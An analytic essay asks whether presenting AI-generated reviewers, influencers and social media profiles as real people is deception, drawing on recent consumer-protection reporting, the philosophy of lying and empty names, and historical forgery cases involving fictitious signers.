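# Does Deception Need a Real Person? AI-Invented Reviewers, Influencers and Profiles

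## Invented people and the question they raise

An invented person is a realistic persona that someone presents as human but that corresponds to no actual individual. Sellers made up satisfied customers, and propagandists made up concerned citizens, long before computers existed. Generative AI, the software that produces text, pictures, speech and video on request, has made such personas cheaper to create and more detailed. One operator can now create many of them, each with a face, a voice, a home town and a family. Some companies use invented people to sell things, and other operators use them to fill social media with users who seem to hold opinions. It is easy to say whom a fake wrongs when it copies a real individual, but less obvious that anyone has a complaint when it copies nobody.

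Most of the difficulties come up in three simple cases. In the first, an online shop displays a five-star review of a kettle under the name Maria Lopez of Leeds. No such customer exists, and the seller got the text from a language model. In the second, a young woman applies sunscreen in her bathroom and smiles at the camera. The clip looks like a customer's own phone video, but a marketing company generated the woman and the bathroom. The third is a social bot profile, an automated social media account that its operator presents as a human user. The profile describes a retired nurse in Ohio with two grandchildren and firm views on local politics, but software writes her posts.

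### The cases in practice

A Guardian investigation of 21 June 2026 found close parallels to the sunscreen advert. According to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026), the newspaper concluded that companies were passing off AI content as real customer experience without disclosing that the customers were invented. CX Network's *Virtual influencers being used for customer acquisition* (2026) names the three businesses the Guardian profiled: Once, a photo app; Maket, an interior design app; and Ashle, a clothing retailer in Dubai. The Guardian also interviewed a company that makes AI clips for brands, which then present them as "user-generated", the trade's term for material made by ordinary customers. The synthetic people in these clips apply sunscreen or open a parcel in an "unboxing" video, and nobody discloses that they are synthetic. TechDefused's *AI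 influencers are selling you products as real customers* describes the posts as giving no obvious sign of this either.

The format has since spread to more sensitive products. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes AI-generated women crying in TikTok adverts for AI companions, "wellness" services and trackers for people who take GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. Crying in an advert for a weight-loss tracker suggests more about a woman's past than holding a bottle of sunscreen does.

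*Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, by the British consumer group Which?, describes a cruder version of the same thing. It covers seven accounts across Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, whose videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. Each told a sad story about a craftsperson who could not sell their handmade goods and hoped the public would help. Comparing the stories cast doubt on them. One account showed a young boy selling cardigans and, in other videos, a man selling inflatables with a similar story. The website that sold the inflatables also sold the boy's cardigans. Stories about a boy who made mugs and a girl who knitted soft toys also led to one shop.

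Which? wrote only that these people "appear" to be AI-generated, because it judged partly by eye and some of them looked too perfect, almost cartoonish. The platforms' responses give this judgement some support. YouTube put AI labels on a number of the videos, TikTok removed the accounts it hosted for breaking its rules, and Meta was still investigating. On one of the websites, Which? also found reviews very similar to the Maria Lopez one. When it searched for the reviewers' photographs, it found the same pictures elsewhere on the internet under different names. That is good evidence that the reviews were fake, but it doesn't show whether the seller used real people's faces for the invented customers.

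These shops complicate the question because the goods were probably false as well. When Which? ordered from similar AI-promoted boutiques in an earlier investigation, everything came from China and nothing matched its description. A buyer who pays for a hand-knitted cardigan and receives a cheap factory one has a grievance whether or not the boy in the video exists. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) reports a case that is harder to classify. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers posted AI videos of teenagers being bullied for trying to sell Christian clothing, without the AI labels that Meta and TikTok require. Semafor could not establish whether the clothes ever shipped. If they did and matched the pictures, only the teenagers would be false. The same is true of the sunscreen advert if the sunscreen is any good, which makes the advert the better test of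 whether an invented person deceives.

Invented profiles have appeared in both politics and dating. CX Network reports that Emily Hart, an influencer in Donald Trump's MAGA movement, was an AI creation run by a 22-year-old medical student in India. Because a human ran her account, she was not strictly a bot, but her followers, like those of the Ohio nurse, saw a life that nobody had lived. Gay Express' *Investigation Raises Questions About AI Profiles On Gay Dating App* reports that the magazine Wired accused Goose, a gay dating app in New York, of using AI-generated men and inauthentic accounts to attract users, which Goose denied. In August, Landymore's (2026) *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers* reported that a cofounder had suddenly left the company after the scandal.

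Coverage of the Guardian's investigation relied on a March test by Which? (2026), in which 70% of 514 British adults failed to sort real videos from deepfakes. That figure is easy to over-read, because participants each saw three videos from a pool of two real and two fake, and failed if they got even one wrong. Someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. If all the videos were equally hard and the answers independent, a 30% rate of perfect scores would correspond to about two right answers in three, which is better than chance but still poor. Some of the errors may also have been real videos mistaken for fakes, and one of the fakes posed as an advert for Boots, a real pharmacy chain. The test makes it plausible that many viewers would take a synthetic customer for a human one, but it did not measure that directly.

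### Impersonating someone and inventing someone

Impersonation is passing oneself or one's product off as a particular real person. In October 2026, after news broke that the actress Mia Goth had filed for divorce, an Instagram account called miagoth_, which had a blue verification mark, posted an AI-generated picture of her in a T-shirt reading "MY EX IS MY BIGGEST FAN". According to gen-ai.news' *Actress Mia Goth says it’s ‘incomprehensible’ that Instagram allowed an AI image* (2026), the picture fooled hundreds of thousands of users, and Goth publicly objected to Instagram letting it spread. Fear (2026), in *The AI Mia Goth selfie is proof of the internet’s celebrity obsession*, connects the picture's success to the public's appetite for celebrity drama, which seems right because the joke depends on knowing who she is.

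Goth is the picture's real referent, meaning the actual person whom a name, face or profile identifies. The sunscreen woman has no real referent. Her advert doesn't need one, because viewers only have to find her ordinary, not recognise her.

The usual terms blur this difference. Which? defines a deepfake as a video that makes someone appear to say or do something they did not, and adds that this person "can be real or fake". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI influencer*, uses the narrower term "AI influencer" for a computer-generated persona that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands as a human creator would, although no such person exists.

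Inventing someone might look harmless next to what happened to Goth, who can point to her own face and to a joke about her divorce that she never made. The seller behind the kettle review did not use a real person's face or damage anyone's reputation, and there is no real Maria Lopez to complain. The argument is that a fake wrongs a person only by misrepresenting that person, and since an invented person does not exist, the fake wrongs nobody. One could add that advertisers have always hired actors, and that a buyer who gets a decent kettle has lost nothing.

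The argument's first step is weak because it considers only the person in the picture, not the people looking at it. Goth's followers had a separate complaint, which was that they believed she had posted something she had not. Taking Goth out of the story removes her complaint, but it is not clear why it should remove theirs. An entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), classes the British adverts as actual harm on this ground, with consumers as the affected group. The entry carries little authority, since an AI system wrote the assessment and the OECD says it is not an official view, but it identifies the possible victims correctly. Ciani (2024), in the legal paper *Marketing In The Metaverse*, considers the much stronger position that any virtual testimonial or endorsement is misleading in itself.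 One reason to accept this is that a computer-made woman has no skin, so she cannot have liked the sunscreen. But viewers may not always take her to be reporting an experience.

### Deceiving, lying and misleading

The complaint on the audience's behalf is that someone deceived them, so a good deal hangs on what deceiving is. Under the traditional definition, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to hold a false belief, while knowing or believing it to be false. That gives three things to check, along with the deceiver's own state of mind:

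- The audience must actually hold a false belief. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", and a viewer who spots the synthetic woman at once has escaped deception, whatever the company hoped.
- The deceiver must have caused the belief. On a common refinement this has to happen through evidence that the deceiver supplies, such as a face, a home town or a shaky phone camera.
- The deceiver must have done so intentionally. Philosophers dispute this condition, and some allow that a person can deceive by accident.

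The sunscreen advert can meet all of them. A viewer believes that a customer filmed the clip, no customer did, and the company designed the clip to look as if one had.

Two amendments to the definition matter for invented people. Many philosophers hold that a person can deceive by sustaining a false belief as well as by creating one. On that view, every new post about the grandchildren can deceive a follower who has believed in the Ohio nurse for months. The philosopher Thomas Carson also discusses a version in which the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he does not believe it is true. That version would cover a marketer who orders five hundred customer reviews from a supplier and deliberately avoids forming a view on whether the customers exist.

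A more controversial amendment would count keeping someone from a true belief as deception. Critics reply that this leaves a person ignorant rather than mistaken. The distinction is relevant to undisclosed AI adverts because much of the complaint about them concerns what they leave out. The traditional definition covers a viewer who takes the sunscreen woman for a customer, but not one who has no idea whether she is real and hasn't thought about it.

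On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie therefore needs a statement, in words or another conventional code, but deception does not. If the seller writes "I have used this kettle every day for a month" under Maria's name, intending shoppers to believe it, the seller lies. A silent clip of a synthetic woman applying sunscreen contains no statement, so it is not a lie, but it can still deceive. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring can deceive in the same way, by leading people to believe in a spouse who does not exist. A lie also doesn't have to succeed, so the seller has still lied if every shopper sees through the review, even though nobody was deceived.

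An old example from this literature closely fits the case of invented people. A beggar with no children says, "All my children need medical attention." Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that he is not lying if he thinks the sentence is neither true nor false, because there are no children for it to be about. Others disagree. But even on Chisholm and Feehan's view he may be attempting to deceive, and a passer-by who gives him money for the sick children has come to believe something false, whether or not he lied.

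People can also deceive by saying something true in order to suggest something false, which philosophers call paltering. An academic palters, for example, when he books a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will take him for a wealthy physician. Suppose the kettle review reads only "Boils in two minutes and pours without dripping", and the kettle does both. A reader may still conclude that a customer in Leeds found this out by using it, which is false and is what the seller intended. The seller can therefore describe the product accurately and still deceive readers about who is speaking.

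### The question and the steps in answering it

The question is whether someone deceives an audience by presenting an invented person as a real human being, when nothing in the persona's name, face or history identifies an actual individual. The traditional definition of deception does not require the persona to refer to a real person, so the absence of one cannot rule out deception. It does raise a puzzle about what the audience falsely believes. Part of the answer will be that a belief such as "a customer wrote this" need not be about any particular customer. Whether the deception is wrong and whether it is illegal are separate questions, since a small deception may do no harm, and a law may ban a practice without requiring proof that it deceived anyone.

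Anyone judging such a case, whether a regulator, a moderator or a shopper, can begin by writing down the supposed false belief as a plain sentence. The next step is to identify who might have a complaint, keeping the audience separate from any real person whose face or name the maker took. The setting matters too, because a novelist's character and a shop's made-up reviewer are both inventions, but only the character is presented as one. The judge then needs evidence about what audiences believe when they meet the persona and whether a label changes it, and has to ask whether the belief affects what they buy, trust or support. If it does, the judge has to decide who is responsible, which could include the brand, the agency and the platform, though not all of them may have intended to deceive anyone. The last step is to consider the law, which has rules on fake reviews and testimonials and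 separate rules on labelling synthetic people. A profile like the Ohio nurse's needs one more check, since she may be one of thousands, and the false belief may then be about how many people agree with her.

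## Identify the false belief an invented person creates

Someone who trusts the kettle review will usually form several beliefs. She may think that the kettle boils in two minutes, that Maria Lopez of Leeds is pleased with it, and that a customer wrote the text. Some of these can be true while others are false, and philosophers disagree about whether the belief about Maria can be false at all. It helps to list them separately before asking whether the seller deceived anyone.

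### The argument from the definition

Deceiving someone requires a false proposition and a person who comes to believe it. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, the thing that can be true or false. For the sunscreen advert, the argument goes like this:

1. A company deceives a viewer if it intentionally causes her to believe something false that it does not itself believe.
2. "A customer who used this cream and liked it filmed this clip" is false, because no customer filmed the clip.
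3. A viewer can believe that sentence, and the company designed the clip so that she would.
4. So the company can deceive her with a clip that depicts nobody.

None of these steps requires the false belief to be about a real person. Anyone who wants to block the conclusion has to add that condition to step 1, which would exclude some ordinary deceptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, Yin has no girlfriend but wants people to think he has one. His friend Bolin already suspects that he is secretly dating someone. When Bolin asks, Yin answers sarcastically, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend", hoping Bolin will think the sarcasm is a cover. Yin is lying on the traditional definition, and we can conclude this without identifying a girlfriend.

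Step 2 needs careful wording because the simpler sentence "There is a customer who used this cream and liked it" is false only if the cream has no satisfied customers. If the cream is any good, it probably has some, and a viewer who believes the simpler sentence would then be right. In another example from the same entry, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. Evelyn sees the fake one and phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit. She is wrong about what she is looking at, even though there is a real rabbit in the garden. Similarly, a shopper can be right that people in Leeds like the kettle and wrong that one of them wrote this review. A seller who replies that plenty of real customers love the kettle hasn't addressed the false belief about who wrote the review.

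### Existential beliefs and how to write them

Logicians have a compact notation for beliefs like "a customer wrote this". The symbol ∃, the existential quantifier, means "there is at least one", and x is a placeholder for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existence* entry writes "Foxes exist" as ∃xFx, or "there is at least one x such that x is a fox". "Dragons do not exist" becomes ¬∃xDx, where ¬ means "it is not the case that". The denial is true because nothing in the world has the property of being a dragon, so it doesn't need to refer to a particular dragon that lacks existence.

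For the kettle review, let Cx mean "x is a customer who has used this kettle" and Wx mean "x wrote this review". With ∧ for "and", the shopper's belief is:

∃x (Cx ∧ Wx)

This is an existential belief, a belief that someone of a certain kind exists. In this case, the person would have to have both used the kettle and written the review. People have used the kettle, and a language model produced the review, but no one did both, so the belief is false.

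A singular belief is about one particular individual, as when the shopper thinks "Maria Lopez wrote this". Its formula is Wm, where m is a name and is supposed to stand for somebody, unlike the x in the existential formula.

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, showed how easily ordinary English hides a difference of this kind. "I want a sloop" might mean that there is a certain sloop the speaker wants. It might also mean that the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness" and would be happy with any. Spanish marks the difference in the verb: someone looking for *un perro que habla* has a particular talking dog in mind, while someone looking for *un perro que hable* would accept any dog that talks. Quine's best-known example is the sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which has two readings:

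- Notional: Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
- Relational: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The two readings differ only in the position of the quantifier. On the notional reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, while on the relational reading, there is an actual person he suspects of being a spy. Quine called the difference "vast" and noted that for most people the notional sentence is true and the relational one false.

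The shopper is in Ralph's position. Whether or not Maria exists, the shopper believes that some customer wrote the review. But there is no one whom she believes to have written it, because no such person exists for her belief to be about. Similarly, in the example that opens Quine's paper, Ctesias can hunt unicorns although there are none. Claiming that deception needs a real referent means insisting on the relational reading, which the meaning of "deceive" doesn't require. That reading does fit the fake Mia Goth selfie, because there is someone, Goth, whom her followers believed to have posted it.

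Quine thought the relational formula had a problem of its own. In his example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and takes him for a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and would never suspect. He doesn't know that both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt, so whether he believes Ortcutt to be a spy seems to depend on how we describe Ortcutt. Quine's remedy was to treat believing something *of* someone as a relation among the believer, an attribute such as being a spy, and the person. This relation holds however we describe the person, but it requires an actual person.

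Some sellers accidentally give the shopper a real person to have a false belief about, by putting a stolen photograph beside Maria's name. The shopper then believes of the woman pictured that she wrote the review. That woman might even be the shopper's own dentist, unrecognised because the picture is tiny, and the shopper would still sincerely deny that her dentist reviews kettles. If the face is fully synthetic, there is no real person for the belief to be about, and the shopper has only the notional belief, which is still false.

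### The objection from empty names

A defender of the referent requirement can point out that the name in the review refers to nobody. Philosophers call such names empty, and several respectable theories of language imply that sentences containing them are defective in some way.

The objection starts from a view usually credited to John Stuart Mill, that a name's only function is to refer to its bearer. In "Leeds is wet", the word "Leeds" contributes only the city. Because Maria Lopez is invented, her name contributes nothing to "Maria Lopez has used this kettle", so the sentence expresses no complete proposition. A shopper who accepts it may be confused, but the seller hasn't given her a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan used similar reasoning to conclude that the beggar with no children isn't lying about them.

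The philosopher McKinsey argues that anyone who thinks names refer directly has to accept this result. On his account, a sentence with a non-referring name or indexical (a word such as "she" or "this") expresses no proposition and is neither true nor false. Because this includes indexicals, the objection also applies to the sunscreen advert, which names no one. A viewer who looks at the synthetic woman and thinks "she likes it" would be thinking nothing true or false.

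#### Russell's descriptions

Bertrand Russell's theory avoids the problem by treating ordinary names as disguised descriptions, contrary to Mill's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jean-Baptiste Botul, a philosopher whom the French journalist Frédéric Pagès and his friends made up in 1995. Bernard-Henri Lévy later took Botul for a real person. On Russell's theory, "Botul does not exist" means that nobody uniquely fits some description, such as being the post-war critic of Kant who founded Botulism.

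"Maria Lopez" might likewise abbreviate "the customer called Maria Lopez, of Leeds, who wrote this review". If Mx means that x fits this description and Lx means that x likes the kettle, "Maria Lopez likes the kettle" becomes:

∃x (Mx ∧ ∀y (My → y = x) ∧ Lx)

Here ∀y means "for every y" and → means "if … then". In English, the formula means that exactly one person fits the description, and that person likes the kettle. Nobody fits the description, so the sentence is false. Russell's analysis turns the singular belief into an existential one, which doesn't need a real person to refer to.

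This easy answer depends on Russell's view of names, which many philosophers reject, largely because of Saul Kripke's objections. If "Bill Gates" meant "the richest living person", anyone who understood the words would know without checking that nobody alive is richer than Gates, but people do have to check. Gates could also have led an ordinary middle-class life. He would still have been Gates, but not the richest living person, so the name and the description are not interchangeable when we talk about what might have happened.

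Kripke's 1973 lecture *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities* adds an argument from coincidence. Suppose that everything in the Sherlock Holmes stories happened, by chance, to be true of a real detective whom Arthur Conan Doyle had never heard of. The stories would still not be about him, because no historical connection links him to the name Doyle used. Maria's name is common, so there could well be a real Maria Lopez in Leeds who owns the kettle and adores it. If the seller made the name up without knowing of her, she is not the person in the review, and her existence doesn't make the review genuine. Russell's analysis leads to the same conclusion, but only because the description includes having written the review, which the real Maria did not do.

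#### Kripke on pretence and mistake

Kripke's own view comes closest to giving the objector what he needs. On this view, a novelist pretends that a name refers to someone and that the sentences in the novel express propositions. A sentence expresses a proposition only if we can say in which possible circumstances it would be true, and we can't do that for "Sherlock Holmes exists". Charles Darwin could have become a detective and had all of Holmes's adventures, but he would not have been Holmes, and nothing determines which other possible person would be. Kripke says that the same account applies, with suitable changes, to mistakes. A shopper who takes Maria for a real customer is making a mistake of this kind, so her thought "Maria Lopez wrote this" would not express a proposition.

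Kripke called one consequence of his doctrine "perhaps the stickiest point" in it. People seem to be right when they say it is false that unicorns exist, yet on his view "unicorns exist" expresses nothing that could be false. He was not entirely sure how to resolve this, but his tentative answer was that a speaker can deny that there is any *true* proposition of a certain form without supposing that there is a false one. In that sense, one can say that there are no bandersnatches in Dubuque without having any idea what a bandersnatch would be. On the same basis, a moderator could deny that Maria Lopez wrote the review.

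Kripke may have conceded too much. In *Kripke on empty names*, Schwarz objects that the lecture relies on a biased choice of examples and offers one about Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed to orbit near Mercury. "I've had breakfast on Vulcan today" seems false if the speaker had breakfast on Earth. "Maria Lopez wrote this review" looks more like the breakfast sentence than like one about Holmes. A language model wrote the text, and that appears to be enough to show that Maria didn't, however her name works.

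#### Propositions with a gap

Other philosophers keep Mill's account of names and say that the sentence does express a proposition, but one with a piece missing. *Negative existentials* writes these "gappy" propositions as ⟨___, F⟩, where F is a property and the blank is where the name should have contributed something. According to the paper, David Braun defends this view and Nathan Salmon holds a similar one, while Kendall Walton takes the more radical position that such sentences, taken literally, express no proposition at all.

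Braun counts simple gappy propositions as false, because nothing fills the gap and so there is nothing to have the property. Many philosophers instead consider gappy propositions too incomplete to be true or false. If Braun is right, the shopper's belief about Maria is false and the objection fails.

A strange consequence of Braun's view is that "Vulcan does not exist" and "Ossian does not exist" express the same proposition, although one concerns a planet and the other an ancient bard to whom James Macpherson credited poems he had largely written himself. Zuzanna Gnatek objected that the two sentences would differ in truth if only one of the pair existed, and Walters takes Braun's side in *Braun Defended*. On Braun's view, "Maria Lopez loves it" and "Tom Reed loves it" also have the same content if both reviewers are invented. A shopper who reads five hundred such reviews under different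 fake names forms the same gappy belief each time. Her existential beliefs remain distinct, because "a customer wrote this review" is about a different text for each review.

Another way to fill the gap is to treat the invented name as referring to a fictional character. Kripke held that "Sherlock Holmes" can refer to such a character, an abstract thing that exists because Doyle wrote the stories, much as a nation exists because of what people do. If "Maria Lopez" refers to something similar that the seller created, then "Maria Lopez wrote this" makes a complete claim, and a false one, since abstract things do not write reviews. Kripke doubted that every empty name refers to such an object, so this answer may not cover every case.

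### How much of the objection survives

Even if the objector is right about names, his argument applies only to the singular belief. The formula ∃x (Cx ∧ Wx) contains no name, so the dispute about empty names gives no reason to doubt that it has a truth value, and it is false on both Russell's theory and Mill's. The seller also doesn't need shoppers to hold the singular belief. They have not heard of Maria Lopez, and a review signed "J. P., Leeds" would probably sell as many kettles.

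The shopper doesn't need the singular belief "Maria Lopez wrote this" to reach the existential belief that somebody did. The objector might reply that she inferred the second from the first, and that if the first was empty, she had nothing to infer it from. But the star rating, the text's position under "customer reviews" and the phrase "I have used this kettle every day" are all evidence that a customer wrote it, and she could take them in without reading the signature.

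The name may also directly produce the belief that the person exists, even if it refers to nobody. *Negative existentials* discusses an influential view that names and phrases like "my dog" presuppose the existence of whatever they name or describe. If a stranger says his dog has been lost since the storm, the listener usually accepts without question that he has a dog and responds to the news. Linguists call this acceptance accommodation. A signature from Leeds can work the same way, and so can the Ohio nurse's post about her grandson's first day at school. Followers who wish the boy luck have accepted that he exists. Linguists disagree about which phrases carry such presuppositions, but the dog example shows that listeners do come to believe in this way that something exists.

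A practical check is to replace the name with "someone" and see whether the sentence is still false. "Someone who used the kettle wrote this" is false of the kettle review, because nobody who used the kettle wrote it. The sentence would be true if a real customer called Jane had written an honest review and signed it "Maria Lopez" to protect her privacy. "Maria Lopez" would then be an assumed name, a false name that a real person uses, and any problem with the signature would be much less serious.

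### One invented woman and thousands of followers

The nurse example raises a problem that a single review doesn't, because her followers talk to one another about her. One worries about her health, another admires her politics, and it seems obvious that they have the same woman in mind. Since she doesn't exist, we need to explain what makes their thoughts about the same woman.

Peter Geach raised this problem in 1967 and called it intentional identity. In his example, no witches exist, but Hob believes that a witch made Bob's mare sick, and Nob suspects the same witch of killing Cob's sow. *Intentional Identity and Coordination* describes a version that suits social media well. Hob and Nob live on opposite sides of a town and have never heard of each other. Each reads a newspaper story about a witch terrorising the town and blames her for his friend's trouble with livestock. It still seems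 right to say that Hob thinks a witch made the mare sick and Nob thinks *she* killed the sow.

The tools from Quine's paper don't capture what makes this true. A quantifier at the front gives:

∃x (x is a witch ∧ Hob thinks x blighted the mare ∧ Nob thinks x killed the sow)

This is false, because there are no witches. Giving each man a quantifier of his own gives:

Hob thinks that ∃x (x is a witch ∧ x blighted the mare), and Nob thinks that ∃y (y is a witch ∧ y killed the sow)

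This is true, but it would also be true if the two men suspected different witches, so it doesn't capture the meaning of "she". Saying that Nob blames "the witch who blighted Bob's mare" doesn't help either, because Nob may never have heard of Bob or his mare.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Some hold that Hob and Nob are both thinking about an abstract, mythical witch, much as Kripke's Holmes is an abstract character. In *Dynamic Relationism about Belief*, Ninan (2022) argues that Geach's sentence reports a fact about the two men's beliefs taken together, which generally cannot be split into one fact about Hob's mind and another about Nob's. This idea fits the nurse's followers quite well. They read the same account, as Hob and Nob read the same newspaper, and this shared source plausibly links their beliefs even though there is no nurse for them to be about.

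Geach's puzzle is about what makes the followers' mistaken beliefs concern the same invented woman. We can decide whether the operator of the nurse's profile deceived them without solving it. Each follower who takes the profile at face value believes that a retired nurse writes the posts, and that belief is false whatever the other followers think. If the operator meant them to believe it, the operator deceived each of them.

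It does, however, draw attention to a further belief. Geach meant intentional identity to cover one person's thoughts on different occasions as well as different people's thoughts. Someone who read the nurse's posts in March and again in May believes that the same woman wrote both. If Nx means "x is a retired nurse in Ohio", that belief is:

∃x (Nx ∧ x wrote the March post ∧ x wrote the May post)

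The formula uses the same x throughout, so it describes a belief that the same nurse wrote in March and in May. This is stronger than believing only that some nurse wrote in March and some nurse wrote in May. If one real nurse had written in March and another in May, the weaker belief would be true and the stronger one false. Attachment seems to depend on the stronger belief, because a follower who feels that she has known someone for months has to think it was the same person throughout.

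The Emily Hart account separates these beliefs differently. If the medical student in India wrote all the posts, followers who believed that one human being was behind the account were right about that, but wrong to believe that this person was a woman living the life in the pictures.

The table lists beliefs someone might form by taking each persona at face value. "Disputed" marks singular beliefs that are false on Russell's and Braun's theories but neither true nor false on McKinsey's.

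| Case | Belief | Kind | True or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle review | A customer who used this kettle wrote this review | Existential | False |
| Kettle review | Maria Lopez of Leeds wrote this review | Singular | Disputed |
| Kettle review | Some customers like this kettle | Existential | True if the kettle has any satisfied buyers |
| Kettle review | The kettle boils in two minutes | About the product | True if it does |
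| Sunscreen advert | A customer filmed this clip | Existential | False |
| Sunscreen advert | A camera recorded a human being putting on this cream | Existential | False |
| Sunscreen advert | She likes it (of the woman on screen) | Singular | Disputed |
| Sunscreen advert | The cream protects against sunburn | About the product | True if it does |
| Ohio nurse | A human being writes these posts | Existential | False |
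| Ohio nurse | One retired nurse wrote both the March post and the May post | Existential | False |
| Ohio nurse | She has two grandchildren | Singular | Disputed |
| Ohio nurse | Some people in Ohio hold these political views | Existential | Probably true |

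## Separate deceiving an audience from taking someone's identity

A shopper who believes that a customer wrote the kettle review is equally mistaken whether the seller invented the reviewer or used the name of a real customer who didn't write it. In the second case, the customer has a complaint as well as the shopper. Courts had to separate these two complaints long before the internet, because forgers signed papers with both real and invented names.

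### Signatures of people who may never have existed

Both practices came before the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, in *John Forrester's Case* (1751). John Forrester bought about £600 worth of iron from a rope manufactory in Leith and went broke soon afterwards. His creditors agreed to take ten-sixteenths of the price, about £375, if he paid in good bills of exchange. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay, and whoever "accepts" it by signing becomes liable for the money. Forrester sent six bills. When the creditors looked for the signers, Cock, a merchant in Crieff, denied that the signature was his. Calpine, a tobacco cutter, had left Glasgow before the dates on his bills and had reportedly died. Nobody could find out whether the other three signers had ever existed.

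The judges were convinced that Forrester had faked all the bills. Scots law punished some forgeries with death, but they doubted that this penalty applied when the supposed signers might be imaginary. Cock's bill was different, "because here was a true man", whose name and description fitted nobody else. In their order, the judges called that bill "forged" and the other five only "false and feigned". Calpine had also existed, but his bill was among the five because the evidence about his signature was unclear.

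All six bills were equally useless to the creditors. Cock's bill was different because anyone trying to collect the money might have pursued him for a debt he had never taken on. The judges considered this risk when they decided not to send Forrester to the criminal court. He did not seem to have meant anyone to enforce the bill against the real merchant.

English judges soon took a broader view of forgery. In 1752, Ann Lewis stood trial at the Old Bailey in London over a deed in a fictitious name. Her case went to the twelve judges, who settled difficult points from criminal trials. McGowen (2011), in *Forgery and the Twelve Judges in Eighteenth-Century England*, describes their discussions as private and informal, although a majority opinion had the force of precedent. The authorities held back two similar cases while the judges decided Lewis's.

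The jurist Edward Coke had said that forgery is properly an act done "in the name of another person". By that definition Lewis was not a forger, because an imaginary signer is not another person. But in 1754 eleven of the judges held that the forgery statute covered fictitious names. The statute applied to false deeds and did not require them to be in someone else's name. Lewis later received a pardon on condition of transportation for life.

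John Sterling was hanged for forging the will of Elizabeth Shuter to get her annuities from the South Sea Company. Shuter was alive and came to court in 1773 to confirm the forgery, which raised doubt about whether a living person's "last will" could exist at all. According to McGowen, the judges relied on Michael Foster's published report of the Lewis case for the principle that a paper can be a forgery even if no genuine version could exist, as long as it looks valid on its face. Under this principle, courts judge a document by how it would appear to the person who receives it, who usually can't tell whether the signer exists.

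American courts adopted the rule and explained it more fully. In *United States v. Turner* (1833), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a counterfeit twenty-dollar note of the Bank of the United States that Abel Turner had tried to pass. The men named on it as president and cashier existed, but they held those posts only at a branch. Justice Story wrote that it didn't matter whether the names were real or fictitious. Ordinary people could not be expected to know who ran the bank, so the "public mischief would be equally great". Similarly, a shopper can't be expected to know the names of a shop's customers in Leeds.

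The deceived person still has to exist. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Smith* (1819), the prisoner had passed a forged five-dollar note of the "Merchants' Bank" to Thomas Entrikin. The judge briefly wondered whether the prosecution had to prove that the bank existed. He decided that it did not, because the prisoner was charged with defrauding Entrikin, who "had an existence" and had given evidence at the trial.

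In *State v. Givens* (1843), the Supreme Court of Alabama stated both halves of the rule. The case concerned a promissory note and a written recommendation vouching that the note's signers could pay it. The court overturned the conviction because the handwriting evidence was weak, and set out the law for a new trial. If the intention to defraud was clear, it did not matter whether the names on the paper belonged to real people. But the fraud had to be aimed at somebody real, because nobody can intend to cheat "a nonentity".

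By the same reasoning, the seller of the kettle cannot cheat Maria Lopez but can cheat the shopper who pays for it.

The Alabama case also shows why a fake review need not count as forgery. The court regarded the recommendation as only a written opinion that the signers could pay, and left open whether using a false one to get money was a crime at common law. A kettle review is more like that recommendation than like a banknote. The old cases are useful for how the courts identified the victim, whatever modern law calls the offence.

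### When a false name belongs to a real signer

English lawyers say that a forged document must "tell a lie about itself". Ormerod and Laird (2021), in the textbook chapter *Forgery*, explain this with a job application. An applicant who claims qualifications he lacks has lied, but his letter is not a forgery, because it really comes from him. If he writes a reference and signs it as his employer, the reference is a forgery. The kettle review could be false both in its claim that the kettle "boils in two minutes" and in its signature, which indicates where the review came from.

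England's current forgery statute, passed in 1981, expressly covers a document that purports to come from "an existing person" who did not exist. Ormerod and Laird give the example of a reference from "Sir George X", whom the applicant has made up. They see no reason to treat it differently from a fake reference in the name of a real former employer. But an author who signs cheques with a pen name is not a forger, because the name belongs to a real person.

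The House of Lords drew this line in *R v More* (1987). The defendant got hold of a cheque made out to M. R. Jessell and opened a building society account as Mark Richard Jessell. He later withdrew money using a form signed in that name. The Lords quashed his forgery conviction because the form purported to come from the person who had opened the account, and he was that person.

In *United States v. Greever* (District Court, District of Columbia, 1953), the defendant signed made-up names on cheques in front of the payees' staff, who knew him by those names. The judge acquitted him of transporting forged cheques and said the proper charge was false pretences, because the people who took the cheques had relied on the man in front of them. If they had instead relied on the signature as creating a valid obligation, he would have committed forgery.

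Some courts are stricter about names people adopt only to commit fraud. In *Mukoto v The People* (1974), a man calling himself Phiri asked a bank manager for cash and wrote a cheque on a non-existent account in the name of Kabunda Store. The Supreme Court of Zambia upheld his forgery conviction, although he had signed the cheque in front of the manager. In *State v. Wheeler* (1890), an Oregon court also treated it as forgery when a man signed a promissory note as John Williams and said that this was his name.

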